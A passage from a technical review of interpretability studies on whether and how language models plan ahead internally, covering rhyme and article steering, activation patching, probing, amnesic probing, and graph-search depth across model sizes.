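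The researchers judged the outputs by three criteria: the steered word had to appear, the text had to be coherent up to that word, and the words before it had to have changed to suit it. A Claude model judged coherence and agreed with human annotation in 80 of 100 cases. The researchers assessed the third criterion by hand. Larger models more often produced the steered word and adapted the context to it, but their text wasn't more coherent. In the best case, at 14B, only 10% of outputs met all three criteria.

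This test is only weak evidence of a link between model size and backward planning. The researchers chose the ten words with the most features for each model, so the models did not all have the same target words. The results also depended on how strongly the researchers steered the models. Strong steering in a story shows what effects the features can have, but the researchers found these features in only a few of the couplets that the models wrote without steering. Hanna and Ameisen describe their uncertainty about these features as rather high.

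### Twenty-three models from 1B to 32B

Maar and colleagues wanted a method that did not require transcoders so they could test many more models. They tested 23 base and instruction-tuned models from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Their rhyming dataset has 1,050 first lines, split equally among ten rhyme families such as "-ight" and "-ing". For each family, they used 85 lines to compute the average hidden states for steering and 20 to test the effect, with 50 completions per test line.

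Larger models rhymed more consistently, and instruction-tuned models rhymed better than their base versions. When the researchers steered the models at the last-word position, most produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering.

As in the Qwen3 couplets, steering could have changed the rhyme by changing the model's representation of the first line. Steering at the last word usually worked best in early layers, where the hidden state presumably still largely reflects the word just read. A model that improvises would also change its rhyme if the sound of that word were altered. The important evidence for planning is again what happened in the middle of the second line.

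Maar and colleagues tested this by deleting the first line and the last word of the second line, leaving for example "And stood for years, enduring every", and having the model fill in a new last word. With no first line to rhyme with, a model has no reason to choose a word such as "trick" unless the remaining words make it likely. The share of new words in the intended rhyme family therefore measures how strongly the rest of the line favours that rhyme. The baseline is the average frequency of the other rhyme families.

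Every model beat this baseline. Lines written under steering also led to the new rhyme family about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. The researchers conclude that steering changes both the rhyme and the preparation for it, even in the smallest models.

The test could overstate preparation because the subject of the first line can also favour a rhyming word. A first line ending in "light" is likely to be about light or darkness, and a second line on the same subject will tend to favour "night" or "bright" even if the model did not plan the rhyme. Steering may not remove this effect, because the average hidden state for "-ight" lines would also encode any subject those lines share. A stricter control would compare lines on the same subject that require different rhymes.

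The researchers also measured how much steering affected the model's predictions at each token of the second line. They counted the tokens at which the most probable next token changed, and those at which the whole distribution shifted substantially. For the second count they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the probability of token i without steering and q_i its probability with steering. D is zero if the two distributions are identical, and they counted tokens where it exceeded 1. Both counts were generally higher in larger and instruction-tuned models. But the point in the line at which the first such change occurred varied much less with size. Steering affected more of the line in larger models without clearly affecting it earlier.

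Some of the rise with size probably reflects rhyming skill. All of the rhyming measures correlate with how well a model rhymes, and planning is hard to detect in a model that rarely rhymes. The method may also suit larger models better. Among the Gemma3 models, the most capable needed only a few example lines for an effective steering vector, whereas less capable ones benefited from more. A weak effect in a small model could therefore come partly from a poor estimate of the vector. The researchers also picked the layer and position where steering worked best for each model, which may favour models with more layers.

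### Questions with a planned answer

Maar and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". They steered the model at or next to the question mark, before it had written any of the answer. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made both "heart" and "a" more common and "an" less common. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

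When a leading question clearly pointed to one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than a question about the other noun would have. Steering worked better on neutral questions, which either noun could answer, and its effect on those was stronger in instruction-tuned models than in base models. This difference was not clear for leading questions.

A shift in both the article and the noun doesn't show that the planned noun caused the change in the article, because the steering vector might contain separate information about each. The researchers examined this possibility in a smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B, using questions about lost keys and similar items whose answer was either 1 or 3. As in Hanna and Ameisen's task, the model had to write "is" or "are" before the number.

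When the right answer was 1, steering towards 3 produced "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3, as one would expect if the vector acted only on the verb. When the right answer was 3, steering towards 1 changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9%. The effect was much larger on one prompt, with "is" in 93% of outputs and "1" in 58%. Adding "is" to the prompt never made the model answer "1", so when steering changed the number, the vector must have carried information about the number as well as the verb. Maar and colleagues call this suggestive evidence of planning, which seems fair given how rarely the number changed.

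### Steering at the newline

Steering at the newline token is a better test of whether the model has stored a plan, because that token contains no rhyme of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both their base and instruction-tuned versions. Qwen3 32B is larger than either but showed no comparable effect, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the newline this way. Gemma-3-27B also stood out in Ma and Rui's activation patching experiments.

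Even in these two models, the newline is only part of the mechanism. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads (components that copy information between tokens) that read from both the newline and the last word of the first line. Transferring only these heads' steered outputs into an unsteered run reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four examples. The heads mostly influenced the output towards the end of the second line. In Gemma3 27B, the researchers blocked attention to each position separately and to both together. The model stopped rhyming and planning well only when both were blocked.

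Maar and colleagues found it harder to steer models towards a particular word, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit", than towards a rhyme family. They steered at the newline to make the second line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. The comparison covers only one prompt and two models from different generations, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

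### At what size does planning begin?

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen call a model successful if it reliably chooses the less common form, which the 4B and 8B models do not do for "an". But they also found planning features in those models and showed that the features affect the article. Maar and colleagues count any predictable shift in the article as evidence of planning, so by their standard these models would already show planning.

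The tasks also differ in difficulty. Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters could answer. Their prompt also began with two worked examples, one with "a bicycle" and one with "an airplane", so it showed both articles in use. Hanna and Ameisen's prompt contained one randomly chosen example, which would usually have shown only "a". A small model that defaults to the more common article would do worse on Hanna and Ameisen's prompt even if it represented the upcoming noun equally well.

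The two studies test for preparation in the couplets differently. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and test whether the steered words make the new rhyme more likely than the original words do. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, which reveals even a slight preference for the rhyme but also lets a shared subject count as preparation. Both results can be correct if the words of the second line make its rhyme slightly more likely but the models still find the rhyme mainly by looking back at the first line.

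The studies also differ in the models they tested. Hanna and Ameisen's thresholds apply to Qwen3, while the smallest models in the other study include Gemma3 1B, which has a different developer and training data. Measuring recall of "an" in Gemma3 1B with Hanna and Ameisen's prompts would show how much of the gap comes from the model family and how much from the criteria.

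## Evidence that larger models represent more without using it

Probe accuracy could rise with model size even if larger models relied no more than smaller ones on what the probes detect. Ma and Rui tested this by using probes and activation patching on couplets in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. At the newline, their probes detected the coming rhyme more clearly in larger models, but changing the hidden state there redirected the rhyme in only one of the 14 models they patched.

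### What probes find at the newline

Ma and Rui trained separate probes for every layer at the last-word position, at the newline and at the first tokens of the second line. They used 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. The word the probes predict comes on average eight tokens after the newline.

A negative control measured how well probes can predict tokens that far ahead in ordinary text. Three models continued passages from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, and probes predicted tokens at various distances. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than a baseline that used only how often each token occurs. The newline probes on couplets were far more accurate over the same average distance.

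Hidden states therefore do not generally show what a model will write eight tokens later. But the control does not rule out a simple explanation for the couplet results. A probe that detects only the word "fright" in the newline's hidden state can include "night", "light" and "sight" among its five guesses. In ordinary text, earlier words rarely narrow down the eighth token in this way.

Ma and Rui tested whether the newline is special by subtracting probe accuracy at the first token of the second line from accuracy at the newline, and taking the layer where the difference was largest. In ordinary text, a probe does better the closer it is to its target, so the later token should have a slight advantage. A positive difference therefore means that information about the rhyme is concentrated at the newline.

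In Gemma-3, the gap was positive at every size and rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clearly above zero only in the largest models. The 95% confidence intervals included zero for Qwen3 from 0.6B to 8B and for Llama-3 from 1B to 8B. With 200 test couplets, the difference between two accuracies can have a standard error of about 0.05, and choosing the best layer also inflates the gap. Neither effect is large enough to explain the rise in Gemma-3, but a gap of 0.11 might be partly noise.

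Larger models may also show a bigger gap because they rhyme more often. If the newline held the sound of "fright" in models of every size, that would help a probe predict the second line's last word only in models that go on to rhyme with "fright", which small Qwen3 models seldom do. The gap would then grow with rhyming skill even though the information at the newline stayed the same.

Ma and Rui raise a related concern, that attention may carry the rhyme from the preceding word to the newline without any later computation using it. Probing can't rule this out, so they used patching.

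### Patching the newline

Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts for patching. The first lines in each pair differ only in their last word, as in "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". The last words in the other pairs are doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain. Each prompt also includes the start of the second line, such as "and hoped that".

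While the model processed the "fright" prompt, the researchers replaced its hidden state at one position with the one from the "fear" prompt. They then sampled 20 completions and counted how many rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, after they patched the last word, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

The table gives the percentage of completions with the new rhyme when all layers at a position were patched at once. Each figure comes from 100 completions.

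| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

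Patching at the newline changed the rhyme in 67% of completions in Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7% in every other model. Those other models include Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, whose probe gaps were clearly above zero, and the three smaller Gemma-3 models, whose gaps were also positive. If the gap measured how much a model relies on the newline, patching should have changed at least a few of Gemma-3-12B's completions, but none of the 100 took the new rhyme.

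The exact patching percentages are uncertain because they come from only five prompt pairs, and completions from the same pair are not independent. When Ma and Rui patched the newline in Gemma-3-27B at the single best layer, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The contrast between models is more certain because steering also produced it. Steering at the newline with vectors computed from 1,000 prompts produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of Gemma-3-27B's completions across layers 30 to 40, but had no visible effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Maar and colleagues, using different first lines, found the same contrast between Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B when they steered at the newline.

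Ma and Rui also checked that patching does more than disrupt the model. At the last-word position, they replaced the hidden state with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about sunny weather. With either replacement, the model produced the new rhyme occasionally at most.

These results all concern the last word of the second line. The prompts fix the opening of that line, and the researchers did not score the words between the opening and the rhyme. So even in Gemma-3-27B, the patching results can establish at most forward planning.

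### How the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B

Patching one layer at a time shows where the rhyme information travels. Replacing a hidden state at one layer affects only the computations in later layers. So if patching the last word stops changing the rhyme beyond some layer, later tokens no longer get the rhyme from that position after that layer.

In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word works well in early layers and loses most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the newline starts to work at about the same depth and peaks at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, in which the model switches from getting the rhyme from the last word to getting it from the newline. They found no such shift in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where patching the last word stayed effective throughout the layers and patching the newline had little effect.

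The researchers then looked for the attention heads that copy the rhyme to the newline. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the newline to the last word, and replaced the outputs of several top-ranked heads together. Replacing the top three had almost no effect, but replacing the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. All five are in layers 28 and 30, just before newline patching becomes effective.

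A head's output at the newline can contain information from several positions, so Ma and Rui isolated the contribution of the last word in two steps:

1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's hidden state replaced by the one for "fear", and stored what each head then wrote to the newline.
2. They ran the unaltered "fright" prompt and inserted the stored outputs of the chosen heads at the newline.

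With the top five heads, this produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's entire hidden state at the best layer. The 90% is imprecise because there were only five prompt pairs, and its confidence interval extends above 100%. Equal numbers of random heads had no effect, and neither did heads chosen for their attention to the comma. Adding more top-ranked heads did not help, and with 15 heads the rate fell to 32%.

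Gemma-3-27B has a specific route for moving the rhyme, so the effect of patching is unlikely to be accidental. But it also has other routes, since it still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the newline alone.

### Is looking up a rhyme planning?

Newline patching failed in the other 13 models, but in most of them, patching the last word changed the rhyme in more than half of completions. These models still use the rhyme information, but they appear to retrieve it from the last word's position when it is needed.

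In Qwen3, the effect of patching the last word rises at every step in size, from 1% at 0.6B to 76% at 32B. This rise may reflect only better rhyming, because a model can switch to a new rhyme only if it can rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that rhyming also improves with size in Qwen3, to about 60% at 14B, which is close to Ma and Rui's patching rate of 63% at that size. The Qwen3 results would support the view that larger models plan more only if the patching effect counted as planning and better rhyming did not explain the rise. In the other two families, the patching rate does not keep rising with size. It is highest at 12B in Gemma-3 and at 3B in Llama-3.

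Hanna and Ameisen's experiments on Qwen3 also suggest that the models look up the rhyme near the end of the second line. Besides the features for an approaching line ending, they tested features that mark the end of the first line. When they multiplied these features by −5 on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly, rhyming accuracy fell below 20% in models larger than 0.6B. They also found the five heads in each model whose attention to the first line depended most on the approaching line ending, and redirected that attention to the start of the text. Accuracy fell less but was still well below its original level, as one would expect if these heads look up the rhyme.

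Whether such a look-up counts as planning depends on what the model retrieves and when. If it retrieves only the sound "-ight", and only near the end of the line, it is improvising in Jacopin's sense, because nothing earlier in the line prepares for the rhyme.

But a model could also attend to "fright" from the start of the second line and choose each word so that "night" fits at the end. That would be latent planning even if the newline played no part. Maar and colleagues found some evidence of this preparation, while Hanna and Ameisen found little in Qwen3.

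Ma and Rui's patching shows where a model gets the rhyme but not when, so it can't tell us whether the early words of the second line depend on the rhyme. One test would be to block the early tokens of that line from attending to the last word of the first line, then restore access just before the rhyme. If the early words stayed the same, they did not depend on the rhyme.

It is also unclear whether the model retrieves only a sound or also a particular word chosen in advance. In all five prompt pairs, the two last words have different sounds, so patching would change both. A better test would pair two first lines that rhyme with each other but lead the model to different endings, say "night" and "light". If patching swapped those endings, the hidden state would have to contain more than a sound.

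The same uncertainty applies to Gemma-3-27B. Its five heads may copy only the sound of "fright" to the newline, in which case the model has not yet chosen a rhyming word. Maar and colleagues partly succeeded in switching between "night" and "light" at the newline, which suggests that the newline may hold something more specific than a sound, but they tried this on only one prompt.

The patching results show that in 13 models, what the probes detect at the newline has little or no effect on the rhyme. The probes' accuracy therefore can't be evidence that these models store a plan there, but the models may still plan from another position.

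### Testing the story-animal probes

Couplets are unusual because a word in the first line nearly determines the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar check on the story task from Dong and colleagues' probing study, in which no word in the prompt determines the answer. They started with 1,000 stories from TinyStories, again kept only those with each model's four most common animals (typically at least 600), and trained probes with 64 hidden units on the last token of the prompt.

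For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, F1 was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer after the first, close to what Dong and colleagues had found for the same model. In Qwen3, F1 did not rise steadily with size. It came close to 0.6 at 8B and 32B but stayed below 0.5 at the other sizes, including 14B.

These scores are fairly noisy because the test set, a fifth of 600 stories, has only about 120 examples. A difference of 0.1 between two models could be chance. The results show no clear rise with size in Qwen3, but they don't refute a rise in the families that Dong and colleagues studied.

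Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the models use this information. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the hidden states at the last token of the first prompt with those from the second. They did this at every layer, so any representation of the animal at that token would change. They tested all the models except Qwen3-32B, which their software did not support.

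In every model, the patch changed the story's animal in fewer than 30% of cases, and changed it to the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10%. Some of these changes probably didn't come from a stored animal, because the patch also forces the response to start with the same token as the second prompt's response, which could itself change the story. If the new animals were spread evenly over the other three common ones, a third of the changes would match the second prompt by chance.

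One possible reply is that the plan is represented at other positions in the prompt. If the first sentence mentions a park, later tokens can attend to "park" directly, and the patch doesn't change that word's hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several features together determine the animal, an intervention would have to change all of them. If the animal does depend on other positions, models could still be planning it, but the probe would be detecting information at the last token that has little influence on the story, so a higher score there would not mean more planning.

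Another reply is that the effect varies between models. Patching worked better in Llama-3-8B, the only model tested both by Hanna and Ameisen and in the original study, than in the Qwen3 models. The larger models in the original study might rely more on the last token. But even in Llama-3-8B, the second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, although the probe score was high.

Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the task requires planning, because the words before the animal usually fit many animals. In one story about a family polishing a car, the model introduces "a small, curious fox", but a cat or a squirrel could also be small and curious. This counts against backward planning, since nothing in the description leads to a fox in particular. It doesn't rule out forward planning, because a model could select the fox early and still describe it in general terms.

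### Why networks encode information they do not use

Researchers had found similar gaps between encoding and use in older, much smaller networks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both the past and present tense.

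The restriction made almost no difference. In one type of network, the probe identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed-tense training, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy in that network type fell to about 63% but was again nearly the same after both kinds of training, so the networks still encoded tense to some degree without needing it.

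Ravichander and colleagues also tested whether larger hidden states hold more irrelevant information. They used an artificial task in which a network classified whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, but this didn't affect the correct answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. When they varied the width of the hidden state from 10 to 600 dimensions, performance on the task hardly changed, but the probe was less accurate in the narrower networks. They suggest that networks with less capacity have less room for information the task doesn't require.

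This is a plausible way for probe accuracy to rise with size while use of the encoded information stays the same. But the analogy with language models is loose, because the letter "c" is useless by design in the artificial task, whereas a rhyme helps a language model predict the end of a line. A large model that encodes the rhyme at the newline may be storing useful information that it normally retrieves from elsewhere.

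Removing information is a more direct test of whether a network uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, such as a word's part of speech, and removed from the hidden states the directions that the classifier relied on. For a classifier with weights W, they multiplied each hidden state h by a matrix P chosen so that

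WPh = 0

Once those directions are removed, the classifier gives every label a score of zero, whatever the hidden state was. The researchers trained a new classifier on what was left and repeated the process until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words and, as a control, did the same after removing an equal number of random directions.

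The table shows the results for the last layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before the researchers removed anything.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removing the property (%) | Word accuracy after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
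| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified the start and end of phrases with over 80% accuracy, but BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Removing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few for a strong conclusion, and the effect on word prediction also depends on how many directions are removed. For grammatical relations, the method removed 738 directions, and removing that many random directions also left BERT with little accuracy.

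BERT does seem to make slight use of phrase boundaries when the words are hidden from it, as in its training. In that setting, removing information about the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, leaving a trace that a probe can still detect at the end. A planning probe's result could be misleading in the same way if the probe detected information in a late layer that the model had finished using.

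The same removal method would complement Ma and Rui's patching. They note that the newline in Gemma-3-27B might influence the rhyme only when researchers insert a different hidden state there. Researchers could test this by removing the directions that predict the rhyme and checking whether the model still rhymes. Doing this at both the newline and the last word in models of several sizes would also show whether reliance on either position grows with size.

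## Evidence that planning depends on the task more than on size

A model large enough to plan in one task may not plan in others. In Hanna and Ameisen's agreement tasks, Qwen3-8B reliably handles "is" but not "an", which casts doubt on the idea that planning depends mainly on size. The effect of size may therefore differ from task to task, and in some tasks it may be small. The ideal test would apply one measure of planning to many tasks and many model sizes, but most researchers have varied only the task or only the size.

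### Measuring a planning horizon

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks by asking how much a model's processing of a prompt is related to the tokens it writes later. They trained small language models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small on one task each, and then proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran a model on many prompts and stored its hidden states at every prompt position and in every layer except the last. In one task, this came to about 135,000 numbers per prompt.
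2. An auxiliary network compressed all these numbers into one of 256 codes. It learned only to rebuild the hidden states from the code, so its training did not favour information about later tokens.
3. A second network assigned one of 64 codes to each last-layer hidden state from which the model chose a later token.
4. They counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and computed the mutual information between them.

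For a prompt code a and a later code b, mutual information is

I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if the two codes are independent and grows as knowing one narrows down the other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided each value by the largest in the same experiment, so only the shape of the decline can be compared between tasks. A slow decline means a long planning horizon.

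In the first task, the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar. Mutual information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. In the second task, the prompt listed the connections of a graph in random order, and the model wrote a path from node 1 to node 2. Mutual information did not decline steadily in this task. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the prompt code contained more information about the second than about the first. When the path had four, the information stayed comparatively high for all of them.

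The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, but the higher value for the second node may come from an easier look-up. The goal is always node 2, so the model can find candidates for the last intermediate node by looking for connections that include a 2. To find the first node, it must also rule out branches that lead nowhere. The tasks also differ in how much the prompt constrains the output. A grammar leaves many options open at every token, while each graph has only two correct paths, so the measured horizon may partly reflect how predictable the text is.

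The compression also loses a lot of information. A choice among 256 codes can carry at most 8 bits, and for the shorter paths the error in rebuilding the hidden states was about three quarters as large as the states themselves. A plan could easily be lost in this step, so a model with low mutual information may still have one. The researchers also did not intervene on the hidden states, so high mutual information doesn't establish latent planning. They use the values only for comparisons.

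Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also analysed ordinary web text, but they measured which preceding tokens and which layers had the most information about the model's next choices. These were the most recent tokens, especially the last one, and the final layers. This measurement does not give a planning horizon for ordinary prose.

The researchers varied model size only once, by repeating the grammar experiment on a model with 0.3 billion parameters, more than twice as many as before. Mutual information fell just as quickly. But the grammar's rules are mostly local, so a larger model would gain little by looking further ahead, and the researchers did not repeat the path-finding experiment at the larger size. Their results are good evidence that the horizon varies with the task a model learns, but they only weakly support the claim that it does not vary with size.

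### Unused paths and multi-token training

Each graph also contained at least one decoy path that never reached the goal. For problems the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided the prompt code's information about the correct path the model did not take by its information about a decoy. A ratio above 1 means the code contained more information about the unused correct path.

They did this for models with ordinary next-token training and for models with multi-token training. Multi-token training adds outputs that predict tokens further ahead, which should encourage a model to prepare for those tokens.

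| Path | Training | Ratio | Share of paths correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two intermediate nodes | Next-token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Two intermediate nodes | Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% |
| Four intermediate nodes | Next-token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Four intermediate nodes | Multi-token | 1.82 | 85% |

The ratio is above 1 in every case, and the researchers conclude that the models retain information about alternatives. But a model could retain this information without weighing one path against the other. If it works backwards from node 2, it can trace both correct paths to node 1 without visiting any node that belongs only to a decoy, and that alone could raise the ratio.

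Multi-token training, which is designed to make models look ahead, helped considerably on the longer paths and slightly hurt on the shorter ones. In the grammar task, it slowed the decline in mutual information only a little. So the choice of task changed the horizon more than this training did.

### Planning and improvising in one model

Each model in those experiments learned a single task. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested whether a general-purpose model, Gemma-2-2B, plans in some cases and improvises in others. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's output into mostly interpretable features, much as transcoders do.

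A feature counts as a planning feature for a later token if it meets two conditions. First, the token must be among those the feature promotes most strongly. Second, suppressing the feature must change the next token and at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. These conditions are similar to those for latent planning. If a feature affects the later token only from the position just before it, the model is improvising.

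The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B was given the carrot line that Lindsey and colleagues had used with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met both conditions. The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so the model appears to have improvised a rhyme that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned. This evidence comes from one couplet, and the two models differ in developer and training as well as, presumably, in size.

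The researchers then took 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned model solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and gave the other 36 neither label. Ambiguous cases were common, for instance because the later token already appeared in the prompt or because suppression turned the output into nonsense. In one planned solution, the model had to sort pairs by their second value, which has index 1 in Python. It wrote "sorted(marks" and then a comma, which left room for an instruction to sort by that index. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of adding the comma, and the program failed its test.

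Some of the cases labeled as planning may not be planning. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the prompt. Judging by its position, this "find" comes directly after "Write a function to", before the model has read which number it must find. The hidden state at "find" therefore can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing a feature there can still disrupt the program the model writes, so the case passes the test without any plan at that position.

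The same model seems to plan in some cases and improvise in others, but the task does not reliably predict which it will do. Gemma-2-2B switched strategies between similar problems and even between successive tokens, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it plans. They conclude that planning does not appear to be specific to particular tasks. Their results count against size as the only explanation, but they don't show that the type of task is a better one.

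They also ran the base model on the 24 labelled problems, of which the instruction-tuned model had improvised 11 and planned 13. The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the planned ones. If the six failures were spread at random across the 24 problems, they would all fall among the planned ones about one time in 80. The planned problems may simply be harder, though.

The base model still had planning features, and some of its failures came from the wrong plan. In the tetrahedral problem, it had features for an incorrect minus sign as well as for the correct "2", and suppressing the minus-sign features produced the right formula. In another problem, it planned for "max" and never sorted the digits. Nainani and colleagues therefore suggest that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan and that the ability to plan comes from earlier training.

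### Searching a graph without written steps

Experiments on path-finding have compared a much wider range of model sizes. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used graphs in which several branches of equal length start from one central node. The prompt lists the connections and specifies the node at the end of one branch. The model must answer with the first node on that branch, without writing out any steps. Because the branches all look alike near the centre, it has to trace the whole branch to find the answer.

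This task measures how much search a model can do internally before it writes, which some plans would require. It does not test latent planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, because the answer is a single token.

Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of one length, with only the correct answer as feedback. They counted a model as succeeding at a length if it did significantly better than guessing (p < 0.00001) on graphs with at least one of the five branch counts tested (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10).

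A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached three steps. Qwen2.5-7B also reached three after fine-tuning, and Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached five. Qwen3-32B is about 20,000 times the size of the small transformer and reached two more steps. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, so the researchers gave it worked examples instead. With its hidden reasoning switched off, it reached seven steps.

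Size affected the number of branches a model could handle more than the number of steps. With three steps and ten branches, the small transformer did worse than guessing, while Qwen2.5-7B was perfect. At four steps, Qwen2.5-7B failed however many branches there were.

Changes in training had much larger effects on planning depth. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the route back from the target, the models solved graphs with 20 steps after only 20 training updates. The best models trained on shorter branches stayed above chance on branches of up to eight steps, while no model trained directly on six, seven or eight steps did better than chance. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers searched at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of easy and hard graphs.

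The limit therefore seems to lie mainly in what a model discovers from final answers alone. Size may still matter, since the deepest search rises from three steps to five and then seven. But the rise can't be attributed to size alone, because the results compare a model trained from scratch with pretrained ones, and models from different generations. GPT-5.4's seven steps are a lower bound, because the worked examples did not update its parameters.

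### Probes for success, difficulty and upcoming paragraphs

Probe accuracy also follows different trends for different properties. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict from the end of a question whether the model would answer correctly. The models solve maths problems in writing, so there the probe predicts whether a chain of thought will succeed. The score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

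The probe's AUROC fell from 0.84 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 0.79 on the 7B version with greedy decoding, but rose from 0.76 to 0.80 when the researchers instead scored the most common of five sampled answers. On programming problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.91 for the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.90 for the 7B version. A predictor that used only the words in the question scored 0.86 and 0.84 respectively, so most of what the coding probes detected was available from the text.

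Reasoning time mattered more than these differences in size. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was switched from low to high reasoning, a linear probe's AUROC on maths fell from 0.78 to 0.64, although the model solved more problems. An MLP probe still scored 0.76 at the high setting, which suggests that much of the information was still there but harder for a linear probe to extract. Lugoloobi and colleagues also cite Cencerrado and colleagues (2025), whose probes predicted success well on factual questions but much less well on maths.

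Problem difficulty gives a clearer rise. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, probed 60 models for the difficulty of maths and programming problems. For two datasets, the difficulty ratings came from human results, and for the third they came from the results of language models. The researchers fitted the curve

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

where ρ is the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. A larger α means that the gap to a perfect correlation closes faster as models grow. It was 0.066 for human-rated programming problems, 0.045 for human-rated maths and 0.020 for maths rated by model results. Going from 1.5B to 72B would therefore close 23%, 16% and 7% of the gap.

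These effects are small. Size, measured on a logarithmic scale, also explained only 40% of the variation on maths problems rated by humans and 12% on those rated by model results. On programming problems, specialised fine-tuning raised the correlation by 0.03 or 0.04 in some 7B models and lowered it by 0.05 or 0.06 in most 32B models.

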